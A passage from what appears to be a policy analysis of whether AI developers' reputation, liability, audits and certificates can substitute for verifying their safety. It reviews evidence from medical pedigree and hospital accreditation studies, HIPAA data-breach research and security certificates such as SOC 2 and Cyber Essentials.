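Even then, the case may be difficult. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter note that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets because courts often cannot measure the outcome, and because it may depend on the buyer as well as the seller. For example, the developer might argue that the hospital told its staff to check every summary and nobody did.

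Very large harms are a bigger problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The amount that a precaution saves a developer in expected damages is

reduction in the chance of disaster × chance of being held responsible × amount the company would pay

where the last term is the size of the damage or the most that the company can pay, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a $50 million precaution would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 1,000. (The numbers are invented.) It would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth its cost. But if the developer could pay at most $20 billion and had a 20% chance of being held responsible, the precaution would save it only $4 million in expected damages. Even if a court were certain to hold it responsible, the saving would be only $20 million. A developer that cared only about money would skip the precaution in both cases.

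A company with a stock market value of $1.5 trillion might be unable to pay for a disaster that caused that much damage, because most of its value is expected future profits, which the disaster would probably destroy. Compulsory insurance could make more money available, but no insurer could cover an unlimited loss. Insurers would also have to assess how risky each developer was, which would require much the same access as an auditor needs.

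The developer may also be unlikely to be held responsible. If criminals use AI to attack a water company, its engineers may never learn that a model was involved. Even if they find out, the attackers may have used several models, or one with stolen and altered weights. If the weights were stolen, the developer can blame the thieves, and the victims have to prove that better security would have prevented the theft.

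The laboratory rule avoided all these problems because it prevented the harm instead of compensating for it afterwards. Its closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that no developer may use or release a model until its safeguards are good enough. The laboratory software could enforce its rule perfectly because it had information on what every buyer needed. A regulator would need someone with the skill and access to judge what each model needs, so this kind of liability depends on verification.

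### A study that would settle the question

The Athens taxi experiment could be adapted to test whether reputation keeps AI developers careful. Several developers, some known for caring about safety and others not, would each carry out perhaps 40 safety assessments over a year. Independent examiners would plant dangerous behaviours in test models and count how many each developer's staff found. Before each assessment, a lottery would decide whether the examiners would publish the result under the developer's name or only as part of an anonymous total.

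If developers found many more of the planted behaviours when their names were attached, reputation would be making them more careful, but only where the public could see the result. If developers with good reputations also did better than the others on the anonymous assessments, their reputations would be some evidence of how well they do work the public can't see. If neither happened, a good reputation would be a poor reason to skip the checks.

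The study could measure the effect of publicity fairly precisely, because it would compare each developer with itself across many assessments. Comparing developers with good and bad reputations would be harder, because there are so few developers that only a large difference would stand out from chance, and the most careless ones would probably refuse to take part.

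## Do pedigree and accreditation predict how patients fare?

Hospital treatment is a credence good. A patient with pneumonia, for example, usually cannot judge whether the doctor chose the right treatment, since patients can recover despite poor care or die despite good care. Medicine still offers a better test than car repair or taxis because Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, has records of which patients die and which return to hospital. With data on a million patients, researchers can see differences that no single patient would notice. They don't need to send undercover patients, as they did to catch Swiss dentists recommending needless fillings.

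Deaths can also reveal undertreatment, which the undercover studies could rarely test for. Doctors and hospitals offer the same kinds of signals as AI developers, with a doctor's medical school serving as pedigree and a hospital's accreditation as certification.

### Where a doctor trained

Tsugawa, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018), in *Association between physician US News & World Report medical school ranking*, studied 996,212 emergency admissions of Medicare patients treated by 30,322 general internists. They compared doctors within the same hospital so that differences between hospitals would not skew the results. Patients whose doctors came from top-ten schools were no less likely to die within 30 days than patients whose doctors came from schools ranked 50th or lower. They were slightly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days (15.7% against 16.1%) when schools were grouped by the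 US News primary care ranking, but not when they were grouped by its research ranking.

The ranking draws on reputation, research activity, acceptance rates, and students' grades and test scores, according to the journalist Carolyn Crist. It was never designed to predict deaths. It might still help a patient who knew nothing else, if graduates of famous schools tend to work at better hospitals. The study tested only whether knowing a doctor's school helps further once the patient has chosen a hospital.

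If the sickest patients go to the most admired doctors, those doctors' results will look worse than they should. Doyle, Ewer and Wagner (2010), in *Returns to Physician Human Capital*, avoided this problem by studying a veterans' hospital that assigned patients to teams of doctors effectively at random. Patients with odd Social Security numbers went to a team from one of the country's best medical schools, and patients with even numbers went to a team from a school near the middle of the rankings. Nearly 30,000 patients were assigned this way between 1993 and 2006.

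The two teams' credentials differed widely. About 30% of the doctors trained in the top school's programme had degrees from top-ten medical schools, compared with 3% in the other programme. Nearly all of the top programme's doctors passed the national internal medicine exam at the first attempt, against about 85% of the others. In surgery, the pass rates were 85% and 60%. Yet the two teams' patients died at about the same rate over a month, a year and five years. The top school's patients cost about 10% less to treat, and up to 25% less for complicated conditions, mainly because the other team ordered more tests and took longer to order them.

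The study covered only one hospital, and both teams shared the same nurses and could consult the same specialists, who may have caught mistakes. The lower-ranked school also supplied more trainee doctors at any one time (twelve versus eight), which may have made up for some difference in skill.

Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues (2017), in *Quality of care delivered by general internists in US hospitals*, found that older hospital patients in the United States were slightly less likely to die within 30 days if their doctor had trained abroad. Across 1.2 million admissions, after adjusting for differences between the patients, doctors and hospitals, 11.2% of the foreign-trained doctors' patients died, compared with 11.6% of the US-trained doctors' patients, a difference of one death per 250 patients. At least for these patients, it is a mistake to count a foreign degree against a doctor, as some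 people do.

The likely explanation is the filter that foreign graduates pass through. They must pass two exams in medical knowledge and one in clinical skills, then train in an American hospital, which for many is their second round of training. Only 49% of foreign applicants win a training place, compared with 94% of graduates from US medical schools, so those who succeed may be among the best doctors in their home countries. At the time, the United States had no standard accreditation for foreign medical schools, so the filter relied on tests of individual doctors rather than accreditation of their schools.

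### Supervisors' ratings and exam scores

A hospital hiring a newly trained doctor can ask the doctor's former supervisors or look at an exam score. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, tested which better predicts how patients fare. They studied 455,120 Medicare hospital stays in which patients were treated by 6,898 new *hospitalists* (doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients).

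The supervisors' ratings did not predict any of the outcomes the researchers measured. The seven-day death rate was 2.7% higher among patients of highly rated doctors than among patients of low-rated doctors, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. The ratings may therefore have some modest value that the study missed.

Exam scores did predict outcomes. Within seven days, patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so the difference is roughly one death per 360 patients. At 30 days, the top quarter's patients were 3.5% less likely to have died, which is a similar number of lives because more patients had died by then, and the gap in readmissions had disappeared.

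Surprisingly, ratings from supervisors who had watched these doctors at work predicted patient outcomes less well than a written exam did. The supervisors may have been reluctant to mark down trainees they knew and worked with, whereas all the doctors answered the same kind of questions on the exam. People who vouch for an AI developer because they used to work with its staff may have the same difficulty.

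The findings about exams are compatible with those from the veterans' hospital, where the team with better exam results saved no more lives. Doyle and colleagues could rule out a difference of 5% or more in deaths within 30 days, but they might have missed a difference of 3.5%.

Certification also gives patients less information than a score, because it doesn't show whether a doctor scored high or low. Doyle and colleagues describe the evidence on certification itself as mixed. Some researchers found fewer deaths after heart attacks among certified doctors' patients, while others found little difference. Doctors' opinions of each other seem no better as a guide. In a 1999 study that Doyle and colleagues cite, doctors were more likely to name a surgeon as a "best doctor" if the surgeon had trained at a prestigious programme, but such training was unrelated to whether patients survived.

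### Accredited hospitals

To receive Medicare payments, a US hospital must pass an inspection by either a state agency or a private accreditor that the hospital pays. About three-quarters of hospitals use a private accreditor, and most of those choose the Joint Commission.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using 4.2 million admissions. It can show whether private accreditation is associated with better patient outcomes than state inspection, but not whether inspection is better than no inspection.

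| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals may have had slightly fewer deaths among medical patients than unaccredited ones in a study by Lam and colleagues. The difference was 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.8), the same as the gap between foreign-trained and US-trained doctors. It was not statistically significant because the researchers used a stricter threshold than usual to account for multiple comparisons. Their conclusion that accreditation had no association with lower mortality is therefore a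 little too strong. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did not do consistently better than those accredited by a lesser-known organization.

*Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (Pellegrini, 2019) gives the Joint Commission's side, though a disclaimer says the opinions are personal. About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals treat the most severely ill patients, but the billing records that Lam and colleagues used do not show severity of illness, so accredited hospitals may be better than the study's figures suggest. Small hospitals also rarely perform four of the six operations, so the surgical comparison was based mostly on hip replacements. Pellegrini adds that a death rate 0.4 percentage points lower means 12,000 fewer deaths among three million patients.

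The point about severity is reasonable, but wealthier hospitals are more likely to seek accreditation, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If the two groups are too different to compare, the comparison cannot show that accreditation saved 12,000 lives either. Even if we accept the estimate, its confidence interval runs from 3,000 to 24,000 lives.

*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, a newer rival that visits every year instead of roughly every three. It included only hospitals with at least 250 beds, which reduced the problem of size. The two groups did not differ significantly on 23 of 24 measures. The exception was deaths from heart failure, which were lower at the Joint Commission's hospitals (11.1% against 11.7%), but with 24 comparisons, one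 is likely to look significant by chance. Kayfes used simple tests that did not adjust for other differences between the hospitals, and those differences could have hidden a real effect. Still, the study gives patients little reason to prefer a large hospital accredited by one of these organizations over a large hospital accredited by the other.

Comparing hospitals at a single point in time cannot show what happens when a hospital becomes accredited. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) tracked Mexico's public hospitals from 2000 to 2017. By the end of that period, 542 of 962 were accredited. In one analysis, deaths at health ministry hospitals rose by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges after accreditation, although hospital-acquired bloodstream infections became less common. With a second method, there was no clear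 change in overall deaths, but deaths from diabetes rose.

Gutiérrez and colleagues could not explain the increase. Hospitals may have received sicker patients after gaining accreditation, though the researchers doubted that this explained all of it. The scheme also gave hospitals little incentive to improve. Accreditation allowed them to treat patients under a public insurance programme, but the money went to state governments, which therefore wanted hospitals accredited whether or not care improved. Some hospitals reportedly met the criteria by sharing equipment or staff with other hospitals, so accreditation did not guarantee that a hospital had enough of its own.

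Accreditation looks better in the wider literature. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 76 studies from 22 countries. Of the 20 studies of clinical outcomes that it rated good or fair in quality, 15 favoured accreditation and none went against it. Accredited hospitals tended to follow procedures better and discharge patients sooner. But accreditation had no relation to readmissions, the results on mortality conflicted, and only one of the 76 studies was a randomised trial. The first author works for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditation body. Pellegrini cites a similar count by the Joint Commission, in which 79% of 170 studies favoured accreditation or certification. Such counts give a trivial benefit the same weight as a large one, and they will look too favourable if journals prefer to publish positive results.

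Some of the studies that found fewer deaths compared hospitals by how fully they complied with the accreditor's standards, not by whether they were accredited. As with exam scores, the degree of compliance may predict how patients fare better than a pass does.

### While the inspectors are in the building

Accreditation inspections might make care safer even if accreditation itself predicts little about how patients fare. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used the Joint Commission's unannounced inspections of 1,984 hospitals to compare patients admitted during an inspection with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after.

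According to a summary of the study by the research organisation AcademyHealth, 7.21% of patients admitted in ordinary weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.03% of those admitted in inspection weeks. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real gap was larger than 99.5% of the gaps this produced. Barnett and colleagues found a larger drop at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%. Since neither the hospitals nor their patients chose the inspection weeks, the inspections probably caused the improvement.

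Mortality returned to its earlier level once the inspectors had left. If an inspection happens every two years and its effect lasts a week, it lowers the average death rate over those two years by less than 0.002 percentage points. The study can't rule out that accreditation also has lasting benefits, because a hospital that had permanently improved its care to pass inspections would have done better every week, not just during inspections. Gutiérrez and colleagues mention research from the United Arab Emirates in which performance improved while hospitals prepared for accreditation, and part of the gain lasted at least three years.

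Fox News' *When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says* reports that more than 98% of hospitals passed. If half of all hospitals are careful and all of those pass, then more than 96% of the careless ones must pass too. A careful hospital would then be less than 1.05 times as likely to pass as a careless one. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that a hospital is careful, though failing would be a serious warning.

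An inspection can therefore change behaviour even when its result barely distinguishes good hospitals from bad ones. For AI, this is a reason to prefer auditors who stay for years, as in the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, over those who visit briefly and issue a certificate.

### Rankings that already count deaths

Hospital rankings provide the best evidence for trusting a famous name. In *Clinical Outcomes, Costs, and Value of Surgery Among Older Patients*, Altaf, Woldesenbet and colleagues (2024) matched each of 13,650 people who had colon cancer surgery at a US News top-50 cancer hospital with a similar patient treated elsewhere. At the ranked hospitals, 2.13% died within 30 days, compared with 3.68% at the others. That is one fewer death for every 65 patients, a much larger difference than any between accredited and state-inspected hospitals. Among the patients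 at highest risk, the figures were 7.59% and 11.84%. The ranked hospitals were also better at saving patients who developed complications, though treatment there cost about $8,000 more.

Heart patients show a similar pattern. TCTMD's *Are the Best Hospitals Actually the Best?* reports that 11.9% of heart attack patients died within 30 days at top-50 hospitals, compared with 13.2% at unranked ones. After bypass surgery, the rates were 2.3% and 3.3%. Readmission rates were no lower at the top hospitals, and for heart failure they were higher, perhaps partly because more of those patients had survived.

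But the hospital ranking, as Altaf and colleagues explain, combines reputation with patients' outcomes, safety, and how a hospital is organised and what procedures it follows. They used the 2021 ranking to sort patients treated between 2014 and 2021. A hospital may have earned its place partly because few of its patients died in those years, in which case the ranking describes past results as well as predicting new ones. A cleaner test would take the 2014 ranking, separate its reputation score from everything else, and see which part predicted later deaths.

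The ranked hospitals also did far more of these operations, averaging 273 each during the study compared with 48 at the unranked hospitals, and the matching did not adjust for this. If practice is what saves lives, a patient who could look up a hospital's number of operations might not need the ranking.

A patient with colon cancer still has good reason to prefer a ranked hospital, whatever the cause of the gap. But the result is better evidence for publishing measured outcomes than for relying on reputation.

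### How much a licensing floor explains

Pedigree may predict little in medicine because every doctor has already passed a test. In an invented example, 90 of 100 graduates from famous schools are competent, but only 60 of 100 from other schools are. Among all 200 graduates, a famous school is a useful sign of competence, because competent graduates are three times as likely as incompetent ones to have attended one (a likelihood ratio of 3). If a licensing exam then excludes every incompetent graduate, all the remaining doctors are competent, and patients learn nothing more about competence from the school's name. Tsugawa and colleagues interpret their results on foreign-trained doctors this way, as a sign that American licensing is rigorous enough. State inspection may similarly screen hospitals that have no private accreditation.

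Licensing cannot be the whole explanation, though. Exam scores predicted deaths even among doctors who had finished their training, so licensing had not made all doctors equally good. Lam and colleagues also mention wide variation in mortality among accredited hospitals. Large differences remain among doctors and hospitals that meet the minimum standards, and school rank, supervisors' opinions and the accreditor's name mostly failed to predict them. The better predictors were closer to measurements of performance, such as exam scores, the degree of compliance with standards, and a ranking that includes deaths.

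Patients can safely ignore where their doctor studied largely because licensed doctors have already passed a test. American AI developers do not have to pass any comparable test before they train or release a model, so careless developers have not been screened out. Pedigree might therefore be more informative about a developer than a medical school is about a licensed doctor. These studies can't show how much more, since they include no unlicensed doctors.

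## Did HIPAA rules and attestations reduce health data breaches?

Data security is harder to study than medical care because a hospital is more likely to overlook the loss of a patient's records than a patient's death. But since 2009, US hospitals and insurers have had to report every breach that affects 500 or more people, including breaches at their vendors, to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which publishes a list of them. Researchers have used this list to study whether HIPAA, the law on the privacy and security of health data, makes records safer.

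### What "HIPAA compliant" can mean

HIPAA's Security Rule applies to *covered entities*, which are health plans, claims clearinghouses, and doctors and hospitals that send health information electronically. It also applies to their *business associates*, the vendors that handle health data for them. According to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, both groups must assess the risks to electronic health data and adopt "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards. For example, they must train staff, limit who can enter the buildings that house their computers, confirm users' identities and record activity on their systems.

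The rule does not dictate particular security measures, and organisations can take their size and the cost into account. Some detailed measures are "required", while others are "addressable", meaning that an organisation can document why a measure is unreasonable in its case and use a reasonable alternative. Encryption is addressable, as Miller and Tucker (2011) note in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, so a vendor that encrypts every patient record and one that does not may both comply.

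The government does not certify compliance either. HHS's *Are we required to "certify" our organization's compliance with the standards* explains that organisations must evaluate their own security periodically and may hire an outside firm to do it. HHS does not recognise private certificates and can still find a violation at an organisation that holds one. In an answer about HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule, HHS says that a vendor cannot offer a certificate in place of a contract.

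A vendor that calls itself "HIPAA compliant" may have judged its own security adequate, may have paid someone else to judge it, or may just be willing to sign a business associate agreement. The agreement commits the vendor to follow the Security Rule, report security incidents and hold its subcontractors to similar terms, and HHS can penalise a vendor that breaks the rule. But careless vendors can sign one too, so an agreement with an AI developer gives a hospital legal protection without giving it evidence about the developer's security.

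### The stalled update

HHS proposed a much stricter version in January 2025, in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. Higgins and Hafkey (2026) list its main requirements in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. Every measure would become mandatory, including wider use of encryption. Organisations would have to audit their compliance and run penetration tests every year. They would also need yearly written verification that their vendors use certain technical safeguards, so a hospital could no longer rely on a contract signed years ago.

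The proposal was still pending in early December 2026. HHS had planned to finish it in May 2026, but has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action". Agencies use this label when they expect to take no action within 12 months, according to LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine take the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise at least part of the proposal (*HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026).

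Some of the requirements are also vague. The EHR Association, a trade body for makers of electronic health records, complained in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that organisations would have to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without being told which ones. It wants HHS to name existing government guidance. Without a named standard, two auditors could disagree about whether the same system complied.

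### Hospitals that said they had met the standards

The best evidence on attestation comes from "meaningful use", a federal programme that encouraged hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. Participants attested that they had met a set of standards, including one on security. For the security standard, individual practitioners had to answer yes to having carried out or reviewed a risk analysis and corrected the problems they found, according to *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a guide from the software company SOAPware.

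Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied whether hospitals had fewer breaches after attesting. Because hospitals that attested may have differed from the rest in size, wealth or technology, they used *propensity score matching*. This method estimates how likely each hospital was to attest, based on its known characteristics, and then compares attesting hospitals with hospitals that did not attest but had looked about equally likely to.

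They combined this with *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose that breaches per 100 hospitals fall from 10 to 8 among those that attest and rise from 9 to 11 among their matches. If the attesting hospitals had followed the same trend as their matches, they would have had 12 breaches per 100, so the estimated effect of attestation is 4 fewer breaches per 100 hospitals. The estimate is wrong if the groups would have diverged anyway, for example because the attesting hospitals had also just hired better security staff.

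The results depended on the kind of breach.

| Kind of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Internal and accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious | No link | No link |

The early rise in accidental breaches has at least two plausible explanations. Staff may have made more mistakes while learning new record systems, or the risk analysis may have uncovered losses that hospitals would previously have missed. If better detection explains the whole rise, hospitals' security had not worsened.

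Attestation did nothing about malicious insiders, which is less surprising. An employee who sells patient records may have a valid login and a good reason to use the system, so fixing weak access controls may not stop the theft.

Kwon and Johnson's findings are encouraging for attestation, because some improvement seems to have followed even a self-declared "yes". But hospitals were attesting to a whole package of standards for electronic records, so the security statement may not have caused the improvement. Their earlier study of 243 hospitals, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), is less encouraging, because it found that compliance had no effect on actual security among hospitals with mature security operations.

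### Penalties for vendors

Until 2013, HIPAA applied to vendors mainly through their contracts with hospitals and insurers. A set of changes called the Omnibus Rule then made vendors directly liable for civil and criminal penalties, with a compliance deadline in September 2013. Liability had worked well in the laboratory markets of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, where the software made undertreatment impossible, but the Omnibus Rule could only threaten to punish undertreatment.

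Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Profiles in patient privacy protection*, estimated that the change prevented 165 vendor breaches by January 2017, which would have affected about 17 million people. They used covered entities, which were already subject to HIPAA's penalties, as a comparison group.

Vendors' breaches fell from an average of 3.57 a month before the deadline to 2.84 afterwards, but the fall was not statistically significant. Covered entities' breaches rose from 13.27 a month to 22.57. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from assuming that vendors' breaches would otherwise have risen similarly. The table shows how much the estimate for the 40 months after the deadline depends on that assumption. The estimate of 165 is Yaraghi and Gopal's main one, and the other figures follow from their monthly averages.

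| What would have happened without the penalties | Vendor breaches prevented |
|---|---|
| Vendors' breaches would have stayed at their earlier average | About 30 |
| They would have risen by the same percentage as covered entities' | About 130 |
| The gap between the two groups would have kept growing at its earlier pace | 165 |
| They would have risen by the same number as covered entities' | About 400 |

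The last assumption is the least plausible, because it would mean that vendors' breaches more than tripled. Covered entities' breaches were already rising before 2013, while vendors' were roughly flat. The main estimate accounts for this difference in trends, but the extra growth in the gap after the deadline was only marginally significant. Vendors' breaches jumped briefly around the deadline and then declined, which gives some support for a real effect.

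Covered entities were also a flawed comparison group, because the Omnibus Rule affected them too. Bloomberg Law's *HIPAA Omnibus Rule Reshapes Landscape for Health Care Privacy, Security Compliance* explains that the rule changed the test for a reportable breach from the risk of harm to whether someone had "compromised" the data. If this made hospitals report incidents they would once have dismissed as harmless, the comparison group's reported breaches would have risen without any decline in security.

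In *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*, Ignatovski (2026) followed the same public list for much longer and found no sign of a reduction.

| Period | Reported breaches | Involving a vendor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 to 2013 | 911 | 201 | 22.1% |
| 2014 to 2019 | 2,150 | 449 | 20.9% |
| 2020 to 2025 | 3,551 | 1,300 | 36.6% |

The 6,612 breaches affected 638 million people, counting each person once per breach. Breaches that involved a vendor accounted for 44.8% of that total. The paper's abstract gives 48.8%, but its counts work out to 44.8%.

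Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted. Yaraghi and Gopal found 279 vendor breaches, while Ignatovski's figures for roughly the same years add up to 395. Ignatovski also included breaches that a hospital or insurer reported but marked as involving a vendor, so more than 100 such breaches seem to have ended up in Yaraghi and Gopal's comparison group. On Ignatovski's wider count, vendor breaches and all other breaches both rose by about 48% between 2010–2012 and 2014–2016, as we would expect if the penalties had no effect.

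Both findings could still be right, because vendors came to hold much more health data as hospitals moved their records to the cloud. Suppose vendors once held 20% of patient records and had 20% of the breaches. If they later held 40% of the records, and each record was 15% less likely to leak from a vendor than from a hospital, their share of breaches would still rise to 36%. These numbers are invented because the public list does not show how much data anyone holds. The large increase also came after Yaraghi and Gopal's data ended, during a surge in *ransomware* attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Ignatovski accepts that the rise might have been even steeper without the Omnibus Rule.

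The evidence that the penalties prevented breaches is therefore weak, though it does not show that they failed. Ignatovski suggests several reasons they might have had little effect. The rule left the choice of safeguards largely to each organisation, a vendor could sign an agreement without putting its safeguards in place, and the government rarely took direct action against vendors.

### Encryption and stricter state laws

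A genuine security practice can also fail to reduce breaches when nobody checks how people use it. Miller and Tucker studied publicised breaches at 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had one. After adjusting for size, technology and other factors, hospitals with encryption software were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicised breach (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65).

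Hospitals with more to lose may have been quicker to buy encryption. To account for this, Miller and Tucker used exemptions in some states that let companies avoid notifying customers about breaches of encrypted data. These exemptions gave hospitals a reason to adopt encryption that was unrelated to how attractive their data were to thieves. Encryption was still associated with more breaches.

The increase came from lost equipment and fraud by insiders, not from theft. Miller and Tucker speculate that staff take less care of a laptop when they think its data are safe. In one case in Detroit, a thief stole a laptop from a nurse's car. It held details of 28,400 patients, and the nurse had kept the username and password with it, so the encryption gave no protection.

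Hospitals still have reason to encrypt data, because a lost laptop does little harm if nobody can read it. The study counted only breaches that reached the news or public records, and the survey it drew on recorded whether a hospital used encryption, but not how widely. An auditor of an AI developer could make a similar mistake by confirming that the company encrypts its model weights without checking who holds the keys.

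Stricter laws have not clearly helped either. In *Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act*, Subramanian, Sengupta and Xu (2024) compared how many people each reported breach affected in states whose rules go further than HIPAA and in other states, before and after the Omnibus Rule. They found no significant difference (P = 0.50) and concluded that stronger rules had not reduced breaches. But they did not measure how many breaches happened, so a law that prevented half of all breaches without changing the size of the rest would have shown no effect in their analysis.

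### What reported breaches measure

These studies share a weakness, which is that researchers can count only the breaches that come to light. For the public list,

reported breaches = actual breaches × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose a hospital has ten breaches a year, notices three and reports all three. It then buys better monitoring software, which cuts the number of breaches to eight and helps staff notice six of them. The hospital is safer, but its reported breaches have doubled.

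Many breaches may stay hidden. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* notes that many attackers have been able to move around breached systems for long periods. Ransomware is easier to notice because the attackers announce themselves. Ignatovski points out that some of the apparent growth in hacking may therefore reflect better detection and more consistent reporting.

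An attestation that requires hospitals to look for weaknesses probably increases the share of breaches they notice, so the reported figures may understate its benefits. Penalties give vendors a reason not to report breaches, so a fall in reported breaches may overstate the benefits of penalties. But penalties can also lead vendors to report more if they fear being punished for concealment.

Counts of AI incidents have the same problem. A developer that monitors its models closely may report more misuse than one that barely monitors them, so a ranking by reported incidents could make the more careless developer look safer.

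### Counting break-ins instead

A better measure is whether skilled testers can break in, because it does not depend on what an organisation notices or admits. HHS could recruit hospitals and vendors and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would carry on as before, the second would attest each year that it had analysed its risks and fixed the problems, and the third would undergo an outside audit. A year later, testers who did not know the group assignments would use the same methods to try to reach patient records at every organisation. The results would show whether attestation makes records safer and how much more an audit achieves.

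This trial could be much smaller than one that relied on publicised breaches. Suppose the testers got into 50% of the organisations that carried on as before and 40% of those that attested, a reduction of one-fifth. A trial with about 390 organisations in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a one-fifth reduction in Miller and Tucker's publicised breach rate of 1.9% a year would take about 18,000 hospitals in each group. The national survey they used covers only a little over 6,000.

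If the testers also attacked every organisation before the lottery, they could see whether those with private HIPAA certificates were already harder to break into. A buyer would then know whether a certificate predicts better security, even if earning it did not improve security.

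## Do SOC 2 and other security certificates predict fewer breaches?

No published study appears to have compared breaches at similar companies with and without SOC 2 reports. Firms that sell the audits tend to offer other figures. For example, RSM Canada's *SOC reports proving security building trust* cites IBM's estimates that the average US data breach cost $9.44 million in 2022 and that 19% of breaches began at a business partner. These figures give good reason to worry about suppliers, but they do not show that suppliers with SOC 2 reports have fewer breaches.

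One obstacle is that no official public list exists, so researchers cannot easily tell which companies have a report.

The nearest evidence comes from financial audits of public companies, which also test controls over the computer systems that matter to the accounts. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, studied auditors who had a reason to improve those tests because PCAOB inspectors had criticised their IT work or another client had suffered a breach. Clients of auditors who improved their testing became significantly less likely to have a breach. The clients did not choose when their auditor improved, so the better testing probably caused at least part of the reduction.

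All these clients had audits, so the difference lay in how carefully the auditor looked, which a reader of the standard audit opinion would not have seen. SOC 2 audits may work the same way, with thorough ones preventing breaches and superficial ones producing the same clean opinion, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The most impressive number for any security certificate comes from Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014. Government security experts had studied attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of five technical controls would have stopped them: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who has access, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent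 tests on a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year.

*A decade of Cyber Essentials* (Anne W, 2024) reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Anne W is an official at the National Cyber Security Centre, which is responsible for the scheme, and attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The article does not give the number of policies or claims, or explain how the figure was calculated.

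Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, gives an earlier version of the figure with a clearer comparison group. It reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The free policy covers only organisations with a turnover below £20 million, so we probably can't infer much from these figures about companies the size of OpenAI or Google.

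Comparing organisations with the same insurance policy rules out differences in cover, but certified and uncertified organisations probably came to the policy in different ways. A certified organisation gets it free, while one without a certificate may have sought insurance because it expected security problems.

Organisations that seek a certificate are also unusual. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) calculates that the certificates issued to large British employers in the year to June 2026 equalled 52% of the number of such employers. The figure was 7.4% for small firms and 1.4% for those with fewer than ten staff. A five-person company that volunteers for a security assessment probably cares more about security than most. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, current and former certificate holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among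 organisations that had never held one. Holders also said they would very likely have put the controls in place without the scheme. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, found that it already met about 90% of the requirements when it applied.

Self-selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. Suppose the certificate has no effect, every certified organisation is careful and every uncertified one is careless. Careless organisations would still have to be 12.5 times as likely to make a claim as careful ones to produce the 92% gap.

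It is more plausible that certified organisations make fewer claims both because they were already safer and because the certificate helps. As an invented example, if organisations that seek certificates would have made 80% fewer claims than other organisations anyway, and the certificate then prevented 60% of their remaining claims, they would make 92% fewer claims in total, since 20% × 40% = 8%. An insurer could use the 92% figure to set prices because it only needs to predict claims. A minister considering making the certificate compulsory should expect a reduction closer to 60%, and perhaps less, because organisations forced to apply might do the minimum.

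A small number of claims would also make the estimate imprecise. If certified organisations made 2 claims when the other group's rate implied 25, the reduction would be 92%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 99%. Claims are also an imperfect measure of breaches. Assured (2025), a trade publication, describes government research which found that policyholders rarely claim even when eligible, because they worry about the cost. An organisation with good technical staff might also fix a small incident itself and never tell its insurer.

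Despite these doubts, a gap this large makes it reasonable to prefer a certified small supplier to an uncertified one, but it is much weaker evidence that certification itself causes the difference.

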